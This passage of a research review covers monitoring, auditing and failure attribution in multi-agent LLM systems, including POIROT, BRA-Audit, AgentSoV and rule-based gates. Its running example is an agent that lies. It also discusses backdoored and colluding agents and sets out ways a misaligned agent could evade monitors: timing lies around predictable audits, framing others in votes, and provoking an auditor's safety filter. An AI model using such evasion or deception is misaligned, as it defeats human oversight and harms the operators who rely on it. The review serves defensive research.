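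One reason is that Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, define the decisive step as the earliest step at which correcting a single action would have turned the failure into a success. To test this directly, the clinics would have to correct a message and let the agents continue from there. Doing this once for each of the first 38 messages, and running the conversation up to the order each time, would produce about 2,100 new messages. Xia and colleagues add that such replays can be unstable, because changing one step also changes later prompts, tool results and how the agents coordinate.

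The definition also works better for mistakes than for persistent misconduct. If the negotiator had misread the email, correcting message 38 would probably have saved the clinics' money. But if it is determined to lie, correcting message 38 only delays the lie until message 43. The earliest single correction that works might then be at message 39, where the bookkeeper could have checked the email and exposed the claim. The definition would then assign the decisive step to the bookkeeper, an honest agent. An operator who suspects misalignment should therefore also look for where the misconduct began, even if correcting that message alone would not have changed the outcome.

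Most methods ask a language model to judge the record instead of replaying the run. The model can read the whole record at once, or it can read a growing prefix and stop at the first step that seems decisive. For the clinics, reading the whole record at once takes 15,000 tokens. Reading a growing prefix takes about 111,000 if the judge stops at message 38, because it rereads the history at every step. Reading a prefix resembles live monitoring, but it is easier in one important way, because the researchers include only runs they know have failed.

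AgentLocate, Xia and colleagues' method, starts with one judge that names an agent and a step. Several evaluators then read the same record and the judge's answer. Each gives an answer with a confidence between 0 and 1, and the method adds up the confidence for each pair of agent and step. This can go wrong when the evaluators agree on the agent but not on the step. Suppose one evaluator names the negotiator at message 38 with confidence 0.6, another names the negotiator at message 43 with confidence 0.5, and a third names the bookkeeper at message 39 with confidence 0.9. The method blames the bookkeeper, although two of the three evaluators blamed the negotiator.

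Xia and colleagues found that neither the judge's first answer nor the evaluators' vote was accurate enough by itself. They used both to fine-tune the judge, which then works alone on new records. They report that it outperformed earlier methods on Who&When and a second benchmark. This is a little surprising because the training examples they describe contain only the models' own answers, with no human labels. If other teams can reproduce the result, the approach would suit a small budget, since the extra evaluators are needed only during training.

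### Agents that investigate their own group

A single judge has to understand every agent's job and keep the whole record in view. *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) instead has the agents investigate the failure themselves. First, a separate model lists every component that could have caused the failure, including equipment and people. Each agent then reviews its own conduct and reports anything suspicious about the others. In the full version, the agents read each other's reports and question each other, with a limit of eight model calls per agent. Finally, each agent votes privately for one or more components, or for none.

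The researchers used 121 cases from the generated part of Who&When and built two further tests with planted faults. RehabTeam is a simulated clinic in which three agents plan robot-assisted walking therapy for children with cerebral palsy. In one fault, the doctor agent misreports the patient's pain level. TradingAgents is a simulated investment firm with 12 agents. In one fault, the news analyst invents a corporate scandal. The table shows how often the method named exactly the right components when all agents ran on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

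| Method | Who&When | RehabTeam | TradingAgents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model reads the whole record | 30.6% | 17.3% | 53.9% |
| Agents review themselves and vote | 55.4% | 63.3% | 85.3% |
| They also read each other's reports | 57.9% | 58.0% | 36.3% |
| They also question each other | 57.9% | 42.0% | 66.7% |

Voting after an independent review also beat the single model when the researchers used the two other language models, although one of those differences may be due to chance. The Who&When scores are less impressive than they look because most of these cases have three agents, and picking one at random would be right about 36 percent of the time. The single model did worse than that with DeepSeek, though it had more ways to be wrong because it could also name several components or none.

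The single model often blamed agents that acted after the one at fault. In RehabTeam, the doctor acts first, and its mistakes pass through the other agents. The doctor was at fault, alone or with others, in 60 trials per language model. The single model identified exactly who was at fault in at most two of them, while the full POIROT protocol did so in 15.

Part of POIROT's advantage may come from extra information. The researchers had it name as many components as were faulty, a number a real operator wouldn't know, while the single model had to determine how many to name. This difference probably matters most in RehabTeam, where up to five components failed at once.

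### How discussion misleads the vote

Letting the agents read each other's reports reduced the accuracy of their votes most in TradingAgents. The simulation's data feed has a harmless flaw: it contains financial results from after the simulated date. Many agents mentioned this, and it made the fundamentals analyst, which uses the feed, look suspicious. When agents voted independently, they mostly named the component they considered the most serious problem, which was usually the real culprit. After reading the reports, many still named the culprit but also named the fundamentals analyst.

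The same thing could happen at the clinics. Suppose the coordinator, the researcher and the bookkeeper independently vote for the negotiator, the negotiator votes for the bookkeeper, and the buyer abstains. The group correctly names the negotiator, by three votes to one. The agents then read several reports about the bookkeeper's strange budget, and the coordinator, the researcher and the buyer add the bookkeeper to their votes. The bookkeeper now has four votes and the negotiator three, so the group names an innocent agent even though three of the five agents still name the culprit.

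Mutual questioning recovered some of the lost accuracy in TradingAgents but reduced accuracy further in RehabTeam. This discussion also used more tokens than any other part of the protocol. In TradingAgents, the full protocol used 78 to 111 times as many tokens as the single model, while independent review and voting alone used 14 to 23 times as many. An operator who uses POIROT should leave out the discussion.

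### When the culprit has a vote

A misaligned agent can use its vote to accuse someone else, and its self-review may also be false. One dishonest vote among five shouldn't change the result if the other agents have good evidence, but many of them may abstain. With GPT-OSS 20B in TradingAgents, 55 percent of the independent votes named nobody. If only the bookkeeper and the negotiator name anyone, and they accuse each other, the result is a tie. In a group of two or three agents, or against a pair that colludes, the vote may fail to identify the responsible agent even if nobody abstains.

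POIROT's original design gives the most weight to agents that accuse themselves, assuming that each agent knows its own part best. This weighting does not help when the culprit denies everything. The weights did not change any result, and Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that an unweighted count is enough.

The experiments don't measure how much a culprit could achieve by deliberately framing another agent. The closest case is a fault in TradingAgents in which an analyst is supposed to argue for an investment but quietly undermines the argument. The full protocol identified this agent in only 3 of 51 runs. Agents that sabotage their task while appearing to do it may therefore be hard to find even when they don't try to influence the vote. An operator could reduce the risk by giving the tool log to an outside model and treating the agents' votes as evidence rather than as the final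 decision.

### Investigating false alarms

POIROT investigates a run after it has ended and leaves a live version to future work. Until one exists, an operator can pause the whole group when an alarm goes off and then look for the responsible agent. This takes time, but the operator doesn't have to guess which agent to remove.

Most alarms may be false, which is a bigger difficulty. In the earlier example, a monitor flagged 575 of 10,000 conversations, and only 80 of those 575 were bad. If five agents each read a 15,000-token conversation twice, once to review it and once to vote, an investigation takes about 150,000 tokens. Investigating all 575 alarms would take 86 million tokens, more than half the tokens a per-message monitor needs to read all 10,000 conversations.

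In 495 of these investigations, there would be no culprit. POIROT, as Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested it, always names a fixed number of components, so it would name a culprit anyway. An operator could instead accept a result only if several agents independently name the same culprit. The tests contained only runs in which something had gone wrong, so it is unknown how often this rule would correctly find no culprit. Until someone measures that, it is safer to confirm that an alarm is real before looking for the agent that caused it.

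## Experiments on choosing where in the conversation to inspect

An operator who has enough compute for only a few inspections must choose which messages to inspect. Random selection gives every message the same chance of inspection, even though a false remark that no other agent uses does little harm, while the negotiator's lie affects the bookkeeper's budget and, through it, the buyer's order.

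In *BRA-Audit*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) use the links between messages to choose where to make a fixed number of inspections. They argue that if agents are inspected only at the end, errors are hard to trace and take a lot of work to undo, while inspecting every agent in every round uses many tokens on harmless messages.

### Counting what nobody has checked

BRA-Audit represents a run as a graph. Each node is something an agent produced or used, such as a message, a tool result or a retrieved document. An arrow from one node to another means that the later one depends on the earlier one. Every node u has a weight:

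weight(u) = rounds since the last audit of u's agent × (1 + number of later nodes that depend on u)

The weight is large if nobody has checked the agent for a while, or if many later messages rely on this one, directly or through other messages.

To find what an auditor would have to read at a given node, the method follows the arrows backwards and stops each branch at the nearest audit point. The nodes it passes, including the given node, form the unchecked context, and the sum of their weights is the node's exposure. The cumulative unchecked exposure is the sum of all the nodes' exposures. A heavy message counts in its own context and again in the context of every message that builds on it, unless an audit point lies between them. The scheduler looks for the audit points that minimize this total within the permitted number of calls.

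Trying every combination would take too long in a large system, because there are more than 10^28 ways to choose 40 of 100 messages. BRA-Audit therefore picks one point at a time. It calculates how much exposure auditing each remaining point would remove, picks the point that would remove the most, and repeats both steps until it has used up the budget.

Suppose four messages form a chain in which each depends on the one before, and all four agents had their last audit one round ago.

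| Message | Weight | Exposure | Exposure that an audit would remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7 × 2 = 14 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 | 9 × 1 = 9 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 | 0 |

The total exposure is 30. Auditing message 1 would remove its weight of 4 from the contexts of three later messages. Auditing message 2 would remove the weights of messages 1 and 2 from two contexts, which reduces exposure slightly more. A later audit covers more of the earlier messages but protects fewer of the later ones, and the scheduler chooses message 2 as the best compromise.

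If the budget allows another audit, the scheduler recalculates. Auditing message 1 would now remove only 4, because messages 3 and 4 are already protected, and auditing message 3 would remove 2, so the scheduler audits message 1 next. The order can change when some agents have gone longer without an audit than others. If the agent that wrote message 3 had gone four rounds without an audit, its message would have a weight of 8, and auditing it would remove 15, more than the 14 for message 2.

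Auditing message 4 never removes anything, because no message follows it. BRA-Audit therefore has a separate rule that forces an audit of the agent that delivers the final result in the last round.

### The schedule in the clinics' conversation

Suppose each message in the clinics' conversation depends only on the one before it in the same round. With one audit per round, the scheduler mostly cycles through the researcher, the coordinator and the negotiator. It audits the researcher in round 8, when the lie begins, and the coordinator in round 9. It reaches the negotiator in round 10, at message 48, which is 27 messages before the order.

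With this budget, picking one of the five agents at random would usually cover the lie sooner than the scheduler does. An auditor reads back to the previous audit point, so auditing the bookkeeper or the buyer also covers the negotiator's message. A random choice would cover that message in three out of five rounds, while the scheduler covers it in about one out of three. Late audits cover more messages, but the scheduler avoids them because they protect fewer later messages.

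Auditing two messages per round, or 40 percent of the messages, works much better. From round 3 onwards, the scheduler always includes the negotiator or the bookkeeper, so the auditor covers the negotiator's message in every round and reads message 38 immediately. Auditing two agents picked at random would cover the negotiator's message in nine rounds out of ten. The 40 audits cover about two thirds of the conversation, so the audit share measures calls, not how much the monitor reads.

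With either budget, the scheduler never audits the buyer before the last round, although the buyer is the only agent that spends money. An operator would also need a rule to inspect every order.

### Trusted points and rollback

Before each round, the scheduler chooses the audit points using the graph so far and the record of past audits. If an audit finds nothing wrong, the audited node becomes a trusted point for that round, and later audits stop there. If the auditor finds something unsafe, the system blocks the affected information, discards the work that depends on it and has the agents redo that part. The auditor then checks the new version before the run continues. In the clinics' round 8, the auditor would already have cleared the researcher's message, so only the negotiator would have to rewrite its message.

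However, a wrong verdict at a trusted point also affects later audits. In ORBIT's coding experiment, one colluding agent left out a security check and the other called the unsafe function. The call depends on the function, so the graph would link the two edits, and an auditor that read them together could notice the missing check. But if the first edit were an audit point and looked harmless, the auditor would treat it as trusted when checking the second edit. The operator's extra audit could then make this kind of collusion harder to detect.

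### Recovery under attack

Wang and colleagues tested BRA-Audit on three kinds of task. AgentsNet consists of five coordination problems, such as electing a leader, in networks of 4, 8 or 16 agents. For the second task, they sampled 150 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning questions. In the research task, agents develop research ideas together, and the score combines innovation, safety and feasibility. In each setting, the researchers told 20 percent of the agents to make the task fail by passing on false claims, misleading evidence or corrupted intermediate results. Most experiments used the model Qwen3-235B, and the researchers repeated each configuration three times.

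The experiments compared BRA-Audit with five other methods. One was PeerGuard, in which agents check whether each other's reasoning supports the answer given. Fan and Li (2025) developed it to defend against backdoors, which are hidden instructions that make an agent misbehave when it reads a certain trigger. In their tests with two agents, the letters "cf" in a multiple-choice question made a compromised agent choose option C. The agent could argue for the right option and then choose C anyway, and the check caught 77 to 97 percent of triggered answers while flagging at most about 8 percent of harmless ones. A negotiator whose written reasoning supports its lie would not show this mismatch.

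*TrinityGuard* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that assigns a separate monitor to each of 20 risks and runs all the monitors in parallel. The paper mainly measures how vulnerable groups of agents are, and doesn't test how well the monitors work during a run or how much compute they use.

In multi-agent debate, agents answer a question separately, read each other's answers and revise their own. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents the method as a way to improve accuracy. Three agents debating for two rounds solved 82 percent of arithmetic problems, compared with 67 percent for a single agent and 69 percent for a majority vote.

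The other two methods are GuardAgent, which turns safety rules into executable checks, and AuditAgent, which audits round by round. Wang and colleagues adapted AuditAgent from the method in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026), which reads only the points where agents' reasoning diverges. The table shows the results on AgentsNet.

| Method | Score | Tokens per run (thousands) |
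|---|---|---|
| No attack, no guard | 0.816 | 26.7 |
| Attack, no guard | 0.441 | 39.5 |
| GuardAgent | 0.574 | 42.8 |
| AuditAgent | 0.714 | 48.4 |
| BRA-Audit | 0.821 | 54.5 |
| TrinityGuard | 0.763 | 55.0 |
| PeerGuard | 0.836 | 65.8 |
| Multi-agent debate | 0.866 | 76.1 |

BRA-Audit restored the score to what it was without an attack. Across the three tasks, it used 17.2 to 40.6 percent fewer tokens than PeerGuard and debate. It used about twice as many tokens as an unguarded group that was not attacked. Part of that increase comes from the attack, which raised token use by almost half in an unguarded group.

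BRA-Audit saves far fewer tokens when compared with lighter methods. On BIG-Bench Hard, TrinityGuard matched BRA-Audit's 86 percent accuracy with only 2 percent more tokens. On the research task, TrinityGuard used slightly fewer tokens but scored 0.808, compared with 0.902 for BRA-Audit. The choice of model can matter as much as the choice of method. With GPT-5 instead of Qwen3, BRA-Audit scored 0.855 on AgentsNet but used 76,200 tokens, about as many as debate used with Qwen3.

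The task score can recover for reasons other than detection. Debate scored higher under attack than the unguarded group did without an attack, presumably because debate also improves the work of honest agents. Redoing work after an audit could have a similar effect. The main results don't include a detection rate or delay, so they don't show how much of BRA-Audit's recovery came from catching the corrupted agents.

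### How many audits are enough

Wang and colleagues also varied the share of candidate messages that the scheduler may audit. They measured false alarms separately, as the share of attack-free runs with a false alarm. They published no false-alarm figures for random placement or for the 60 percent share.

| Audit share | Reasoning: score | Reasoning: tokens (thousands) | Reasoning: false alarms | Research: score | Research: tokens (thousands) | Research: false alarms |
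|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.760 | 6.90 | 0% | 0.757 | 33.2 | 0% |
| 40%, placed at random | 0.820 | 8.01 | – | 0.821 | 37.4 | – |
| 40%, BRA-Audit | 0.860 | 8.18 | 4.7% | 0.902 | 38.5 | 6% |
| 60% | 0.873 | 9.57 | – | 0.906 | 42.9 | – |
| 100% | 0.893 | 11.31 | 12% | 0.897 | 46.8 | 16% |

The first audits helped the most. With no audits, the attacked group scored 0.393 on the reasoning questions. Auditing 20 percent of the candidates nearly doubled that score and increased token use by only 2 percent. Going from 20 to 40 percent added 0.10 to the score and used 19 percent more tokens, while going from 40 to 100 percent added only 0.033 and used 38 percent more. On the research task, auditing every candidate did no better than auditing 40 percent.

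More frequent audits also save some repair work, because agents have built less on an error by the time the auditor finds it. On the research task, raising the audit rate from 20 to 100 percent increased audit tokens from 2,200 to 11,100 but cut rollback tokens from 13,100 to 5,600.

Random placement at 40 percent is the most informative comparison, because it separates the benefit of choosing good points from the benefit of auditing at all. It achieved 91 percent of BRA-Audit's improvement over no audits on the reasoning questions and 85 percent on the research task. The difference on the reasoning questions is six of 150 answers, so it might disappear with other questions. The gap of 0.081 on the research task is more convincing. An operator who can't easily build a dependency graph would therefore lose fairly little by placing audits at random, at least with this budget. There is no such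 comparison at 20 percent, where the clinics' example suggests that the scheduler could do worse than chance.

At 40 percent, the auditor raised false alarms in 7 of 150 harmless reasoning runs and 6 of 100 harmless research runs. These rates are close to the 5 percent false-alarm rate that made most alarms false in the earlier example. In BRA-Audit, a false alarm leads to repeated work rather than a human review, so the operator can tolerate more of them. The auditor raised no false alarms at 20 percent, which is encouraging, but with so few runs the true rate could be as high as 2 or 3 percent.

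The token counts in the table come from runs under attack, but most real runs are probably harmless. If audits used as many tokens in a harmless run as in an attacked one, auditing 40 percent would increase token use by about 39 percent in a reasoning run and 25 percent in a research run. These figures are a better guide to everyday overhead than the doubling on AgentsNet, but they are still high for a permanent safeguard.

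### What the weights contribute

To test the two parts of the weight, the researchers removed each in turn. Without the number of rounds since the last audit, the AgentsNet score fell from 0.821 to 0.758. Without the number of dependent messages, it fell to 0.793. Both versions also used more tokens. Returning to agents not checked recently therefore contributed more than the graph did. Without the round count, the scheduler would audit the same two clinic agents in every round, a problem that Halme and Koivunen described for monitors that always watch the highest scores.

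Token use also depended on how the agents were connected. Networks with a few highly connected agents used 47,800 tokens, compared with 55,600 in networks of tight clusters and 60,100 in networks where agents talked only to near neighbours. One likely reason is that auditing a highly connected agent shortens the contexts of many others. Larger groups still used more tokens, with 18,900 for 4 agents and 102,800 for 16, but the total stayed at about twice that of a run without an attack.

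### Corrupted work and misaligned agents

Wang and colleagues call an agent malicious if its output may mislead others, whether through intent, a hallucination or a faulty tool. That definition is reasonable for an operator who mainly wants correct results. But the agents in the attack had instructions to make the task fail, so successful misbehaviour lowered the score. The clinics' negotiator, by contrast, completes the purchase at a higher price, and a test that scored only whether the refrigerators arrived would show no problem. Similarly, ORBIT's colluding agents could fix their bugs and leave a security hole behind.

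The schedule also ignores what messages contain, so an open threat gets the same weight as a greeting from the same agent at the same place in the graph. In the published algorithm, an audit resets the agent's gap even if the auditor finds something wrong, so an agent that the auditor has just caught becomes less likely to be audited in the next round. DE-CuSum, by contrast, keeps reading an agent's messages after a flag. An operator could easily fix this flaw in the schedule by auditing an agent for several rounds after any unsafe verdict.

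*PropGuard* (2026) uses content in this way, following the likely spread from nodes that already look suspicious. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Kurni, 2026) compares checks on close votes with the same number of random checks. A clear majority can still be wrong, because several agents may have relied on the same false source.

An advantage of a schedule that ignores content is that an agent can't avoid an audit by wording its messages carefully. But the schedule is predictable, so an agent could avoid an audit by timing its messages. With one audit per round, the clinics' negotiator could lie in about two rounds out of three without any risk. Placing some of the audits at random would make every lie risky, and the results for random placement suggest that this would weaken monitoring only slightly.

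### Observation points borrowed from factories

BRA-Audit counts every dependent message equally, no matter how many steps later it comes. *AgentSoV* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses recorded runs to estimate how strongly a fault at one stage affects later stages. The name refers to stream of variation, a method from manufacturing. If one station on an assembly line positions a part badly, the error can show up at several later stations, and engineers model this spread to decide where to put sensors.

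AgentSoV divides a run into stages, such as retrieving information, reasoning and answering. Two equations describe each stage:

state = F × previous state + B × input + H × fault + random variation

measurement = C × state + noise

The state is a list of numbers that describes the condition of the work at this stage, and usually nobody can observe it directly. The matrices F, B, H and C can differ from stage to stage. F describes how much of an earlier deviation survives, so a stage that corrects errors has small values in F. B and H describe how inputs and faults enter the state. The measurement is what the monitor observes, and C describes which parts of the state the measurement reveals. AgentSoV builds the measurement from the log, for example by counting failed tool calls or converting a message into 16 numbers that represent its meaning.

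The researchers fit the model to recorded runs without faults so that it can predict what each stage normally looks like. A fault causes a series of deviations from these predictions. Multiplying the matrices along the way gives the expected deviations for a fault at any stage, and AgentSoV searches for the faults that best explain the whole series.

If the operator can observe only b stages, the best ones are those whose measurements distinguish the possible faults most clearly. AgentSoV chooses the set S of at most b stages that maximises

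log det(Σ I_ℓ + ηI)

where the sum runs over the chosen stages. The matrix I_ℓ contains the information that the measurement at stage ℓ gives about each fault, compared with normal variation. I is the identity matrix, and η is a tiny number that prevents the determinant from being exactly zero.

Suppose a fault in either the negotiator or the bookkeeper could cause a wrong order, and each fault shifts every measurement it reaches by one unit. The negotiator's message reflects only the negotiator's fault, which gives the pair (1, 0). The bookkeeper's message and the buyer's order each reflect the sum of both faults, so each has the pair (1, 1). If the noise in each measurement has a variance of 1, the two possible kinds of choice compare as follows.

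| Stages observed | Sum of the information matrices | Determinant |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper and buyer | rows (2, 2) and (2, 2) | 2 × 2 − 2 × 2 = 0 |
| Negotiator and buyer | rows (2, 1) and (1, 1) | 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1 |

Observing both the bookkeeper and the buyer would be wasteful, because the second observation repeats the first and the operator still couldn't tell which agent was at fault. Observing the negotiator and either the buyer or the bookkeeper would let the operator tell. BRA-Audit's exposure measure doesn't account for this redundancy, because it estimates only how much unchecked material reaches later messages.

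The choice of stages depends on old logs. If the clinics replaced the negotiator's language model or added an agent, they would probably have to collect new runs and refit the model used to choose stages, while BRA-Audit could start from the current graph. Zhang and colleagues also use the complete run to locate a fault, so their experiments test diagnosis after the run and don't show how early a monitor could raise an alarm.

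### Diagnosis from a few stages

Zhang and colleagues used three sets of recorded runs. The first has 164 runs in which a single agent calls tools, and 103 of them contain a failure. The second has 94 runs of Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs specialist agents such as a web surfer and a coder, and 54 of them have a labelled failure. The third, AEGIS, has 156 test runs with five agents and artificially inserted faults.

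When AgentSoV observed every stage, it identified the right step in 37.5 percent of failures in the tool-calling runs and 39.3 percent in the Magentic-One runs. GPT-5.5, given the whole record at once, identified the right step in 16.5 and 31.5 percent, respectively. On AEGIS, AgentSoV identified exactly the right set of faulty agents in 46.8 percent of runs, compared with 16.5 percent for GPT-5.5.

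The researchers then limited the number of stages that AgentSoV could observe. In the tool-calling runs, it benefited from observing more stages. In the Magentic-One runs, observing 10 percent of the stages was enough to match its accuracy with full observation. That would be a large reduction in monitoring, but with 54 failures, an accuracy of 39 percent has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the limited version could still be considerably less accurate. Zhang and colleagues also discuss how accuracy changes with the budget, but not how their chosen stages compare with the same number of random ones. That comparison matters because BRA-Audit's results show how much of the benefit random placement can provide.

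Hiding the web surfer's output in the Magentic-One runs, or Agent 4's output in AEGIS, reduced diagnostic accuracy the most. But hiding the output of Agent 1 or Agent 5 in AEGIS improved accuracy, probably because their messages varied for reasons unrelated to the fault. An operator may therefore have reason to ignore some agents even with enough compute to read every agent's messages.

In these experiments, AgentSoV took about 0.02 seconds per tool-calling run on a laptop processor and used no language model to judge the record, so observing fewer stages saved hardly any compute. The method would save much more if it were used to choose where to run compute-heavy checks by a language model. But a language model wouldn't necessarily detect a lie at a stage where simple measurements separate faults well, so an operator would have to test that first.

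AgentSoV's estimates could also improve BRA-Audit's weights. Zhang and colleagues removed inputs from the fitted model to estimate how much each one affects later stages. In the Magentic-One runs, the input one stage before a failure had an average influence of 0.40 on the stage where the failure occurred, and the input four stages before had an average influence of 0.13. The decline was less regular in the tool-calling runs. If influence usually fades this fast, BRA-Audit gives too much weight to messages at the start of a long conversation, because it counts all later messages equally. The scheduler could count distant messages for less, although it would still choose message 2 in the chain of four if each further step counted half as much as the one before.

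Zhang and colleagues know of no dedicated benchmark for placing monitors under a budget and offer their own experiments as a starting point. A good benchmark would compare placement rules, including random choice, on the same runs with the same auditor and the same number of calls. It would need many harmless runs, and also runs in which an agent begins to misbehave partway through but still completes its task.

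## Experiments on cheap checks that call a costly monitor

Unlike BRA-Audit, whose schedule doesn't depend on what messages contain, a gate runs a quick check on each message or action to decide whether to call the more compute-intensive monitor.

In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) built a gate from simple rules and compared it with a monitor that checks every action.

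### Rules that select actions for audit

The system logs each agent's actions, written reasoning, and exchanges with tools and other agents. Before an agent carries out an action, ordinary code checks the action against a list of rules. A single-event rule considers only the pending action, for example whether a shell command contains a certain pattern. A sequence rule also requires an earlier event in the log, for example that an agent about to send a message out has already read sensitive data.

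If a rule fires, the system pauses the action while a language model, the auditor, reads the agent's most recent log entries, the task and a description of the rule. The auditor sees messages from other agents in full and ordinary tool output, such as web pages, in shortened form. The auditor then labels the action benign, suspicious or malicious. After one malicious verdict or three suspicious ones, the system blocks the pending action and shuts the agent down.

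At the clinics, a rule that selects every payment would send the buyer's order to the auditor just before the order goes out. The auditor would read the negotiator's claim that the cheapest supplier had withdrawn, but probably not the supplier's email, because only the negotiator opened it. If the auditor did flag the order as suspicious, the system would shut down the buyer, even though the buyer is honest.

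### An optimiser that rewrites the rules

Zhang and colleagues started with a single rule, which selected every action that changes something or sends information out, and a general instruction for the auditor. In each round, another language model, the optimiser, read the current rules and instruction, statistics on how often the rules had fired, and examples of missed bad runs and wrongly flagged harmless ones. It then proposed new rules and a new instruction. The researchers accepted a proposal only if it increased

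J = detection rate − false-alarm rate − λ × C / C₀

where C is the average number of audit tokens per run, C₀ is the same number for the starting version, and λ sets the price of tokens. They used λ = 0.1, so saving half of the original tokens counted as much as 5 percentage points of detection. After five rounds on 80 runs, the detection rate had risen from 47.5 to 95 percent and the false-alarm rate from 5 to 7.5 percent, while token use had fallen by more than half.

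The formula gives equal weight to a percentage point of detection and a percentage point of false alarms. That is reasonable when half of the runs are bad, as they were during tuning. But if only 100 of 10,000 runs are bad, one more point of detection catches one more bad run, while one more point in the false-alarm rate adds 99 false alarms. An operator who expects misconduct to be rare should therefore give false alarms a much larger weight before letting an optimiser write the rules.

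### The test on unseen tasks

Zhang and colleagues replayed published runs by four older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, from the OpenAgentSafety benchmark. In this benchmark, an agent does office work with a shell, a browser and a chat program, and simulated coworkers sometimes press it to do something unsafe. The final test had 81 unsafe and 68 safe runs on tasks that were not used in the optimisation.

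| What the auditor checks | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Actions selected by the untuned gate | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Actions selected by the tuned gate | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned gate used 69 percent fewer tokens than full auditing, but its detection rate was about 9 percentage points lower. It caught 59 unsafe runs, while full auditing caught 66. Full auditing caught ten that the gate missed, and the gate caught three that full auditing missed, so the difference could be due to chance. The drop in false alarms, from eight runs to four, could also be due to chance.

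More surprisingly, the untuned gate selected almost three times as many actions as the tuned one but caught only half as many unsafe runs, so better instructions for the auditor probably account for much of the improvement. But the researchers tuned the rules and instructions together, so their results don't show how much each contributed.

The untuned gate may not have saved much money either. An auditor that checks consecutive actions rereads a lot of text that the provider has stored from the previous call, and providers usually charge less for stored text. The untuned gate cut stored text from 21,100 to 6,400 tokens per run but slightly increased new input, from 24,800 to 26,300. The tuned gate reduced both by about 70 percent.

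In five of the ten runs that only full auditing caught, the gate had skipped the decisive action. One was a software package upgrade and another was a call from Python code, neither of which matched the gate's keywords. The third was a final report that no rule covered. The other two were browser clicks, which the log recorded only as element numbers, so the gate could not distinguish a click on "delete" from a click on "next." Recording the button's label would be an easy improvement. In the other five runs, the auditor did check the relevant actions, but its verdicts were too mild or too few of them were suspicious. Sending it more actions wouldn't necessarily have helped in those runs.

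These detection rates are probably somewhat optimistic. The researchers kept only runs on which a rule-based check of the outcome and a language model's judgement agreed, and left out those in which the agent attempted something unsafe but didn't complete it. These unclear cases are likely harder for a monitor. Some of the harm in OpenAgentSafety also comes from careless work rather than misalignment.

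### When the auditor refuses to answer

In 14 of the 59 runs that the tuned system caught, the model provider's safety filter rejected the auditor's request, and Zhang and colleagues counted the rejection as an alarm. The auditor itself never flagged these runs. Without these 14 detections, the detection rate would be 55.6 percent. The rate could be higher, because auditing stopped after a rejection and a later action might have triggered a real alarm. Full auditing had the same problem, and its detection rate would also fall, to no less than 64.2 percent.

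A refusal is some evidence here that a run is unsafe, since refusals occurred in 14 unsafe runs but only one safe run. But it comes without an explanation, so a reviewer doesn't know what to look for. The filter may also react to a single word. In one case, the task asked for screenshots taken "silently" every few seconds, and the refusals stopped when the researchers removed "silently." A provider could also suddenly change the monitor's detection rate by adjusting its filter.

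The auditor's refusals are riskier in a group of agents, because the auditor receives other agents' messages in full. If every refusal counts as an alarm, a misaligned agent could send another agent text that triggers the filter and get that agent shut down. If the system ignores refusals, the misaligned agent could put the same text in its own messages to avoid an audit. When the auditor refuses, it seems safest to pause the action and send it to a different model or a person.

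### False alarms on other runs

On a separate validation set of 74 runs, the tuned system caught 78 percent of unsafe runs but also flagged 8 of the 33 safe ones (24.2 percent). If 1 percent of runs were unsafe, about 3 percent of alarms would be real at these rates, compared with 11 percent at the rates from the final test. The validation set is easier than the final test in one respect, because 32 of its 51 tasks also appeared in the tuning data with other agent models. An operator therefore can't rely on the final test's 5.9 percent false-alarm rate without measuring false alarms on their own traffic.

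Five of the eight false alarms came from the rule that flags a run after three suspicious verdicts. On the final test, the same rule caught eight unsafe runs and caused one false alarm. Unlike a CUSUM score, the count of suspicious verdicts never falls, so a long harmless run has more chances to reach three. Lowering the count after each benign verdict might help, but the researchers didn't test that.

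### Two simulated groups of agents

Zhang and colleagues also recorded two small multi-agent systems running Claude Haiku 4.5. In the first, an outside attacker sent messages to persuade the system to reveal a secret key. In the second, a compromised agent tried to trick another agent into destroying a data store by presenting the command as routine maintenance. Each system had ten attack runs and ten benign ones.

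With and without the gate, the auditor flagged every attack at the harmful action and flagged no benign runs. The gate cut tokens per run by 82 percent in the first system, from 72,200 to 13,100, and by 86 percent in the second, from 27,300 to 3,800. In the second system, the gate called the auditor about once per attack and never in a benign run.

The gate detected all ten attacks and raised no false alarms in ten benign runs, but with so few runs, these results are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 69 percent and a false-alarm rate as high as 31 percent. The benign runs contained no legitimate sensitive operations, such as an authorised deletion, which would have used up tokens and might have caused false alarms. Each attack had to end in one conspicuous action, either a request for the key or a destructive command, so the gate didn't have to recognise harm spread over several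 agents. Because the researchers replayed recorded runs, the test doesn't show what the agents would have done after a block.

### Reusing earlier verdicts

An operator can also save model calls by reusing the monitor's earlier approvals. *AgentSentinel* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for a single agent that controls a computer. The system intercepts sensitive operations, such as opening a file or connecting to a server, and pauses the program until a check is complete. It applies fixed rules first. If they don't decide the case, it looks for an earlier approval, which may apply to the next occurrence only, to the current task or to all tasks. If it finds none, a language model checks the operation.

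In 60 attack scenarios, the system intercepted 4,990 operations. It used rules to decide 56 percent of them, earlier approvals for 14 percent and the language model for the remaining 30 percent. On average across four models, the system defended successfully in 79.6 percent of scenarios, compared with 29.2 percent for a version that read only the conversation and tool calls, not the operations they caused on the computer.

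The remaining 30 percent still amounted to about 25 model calls per scenario, or 2.8 each time the agent used a tool. That is about three times as many as the weaker version made.

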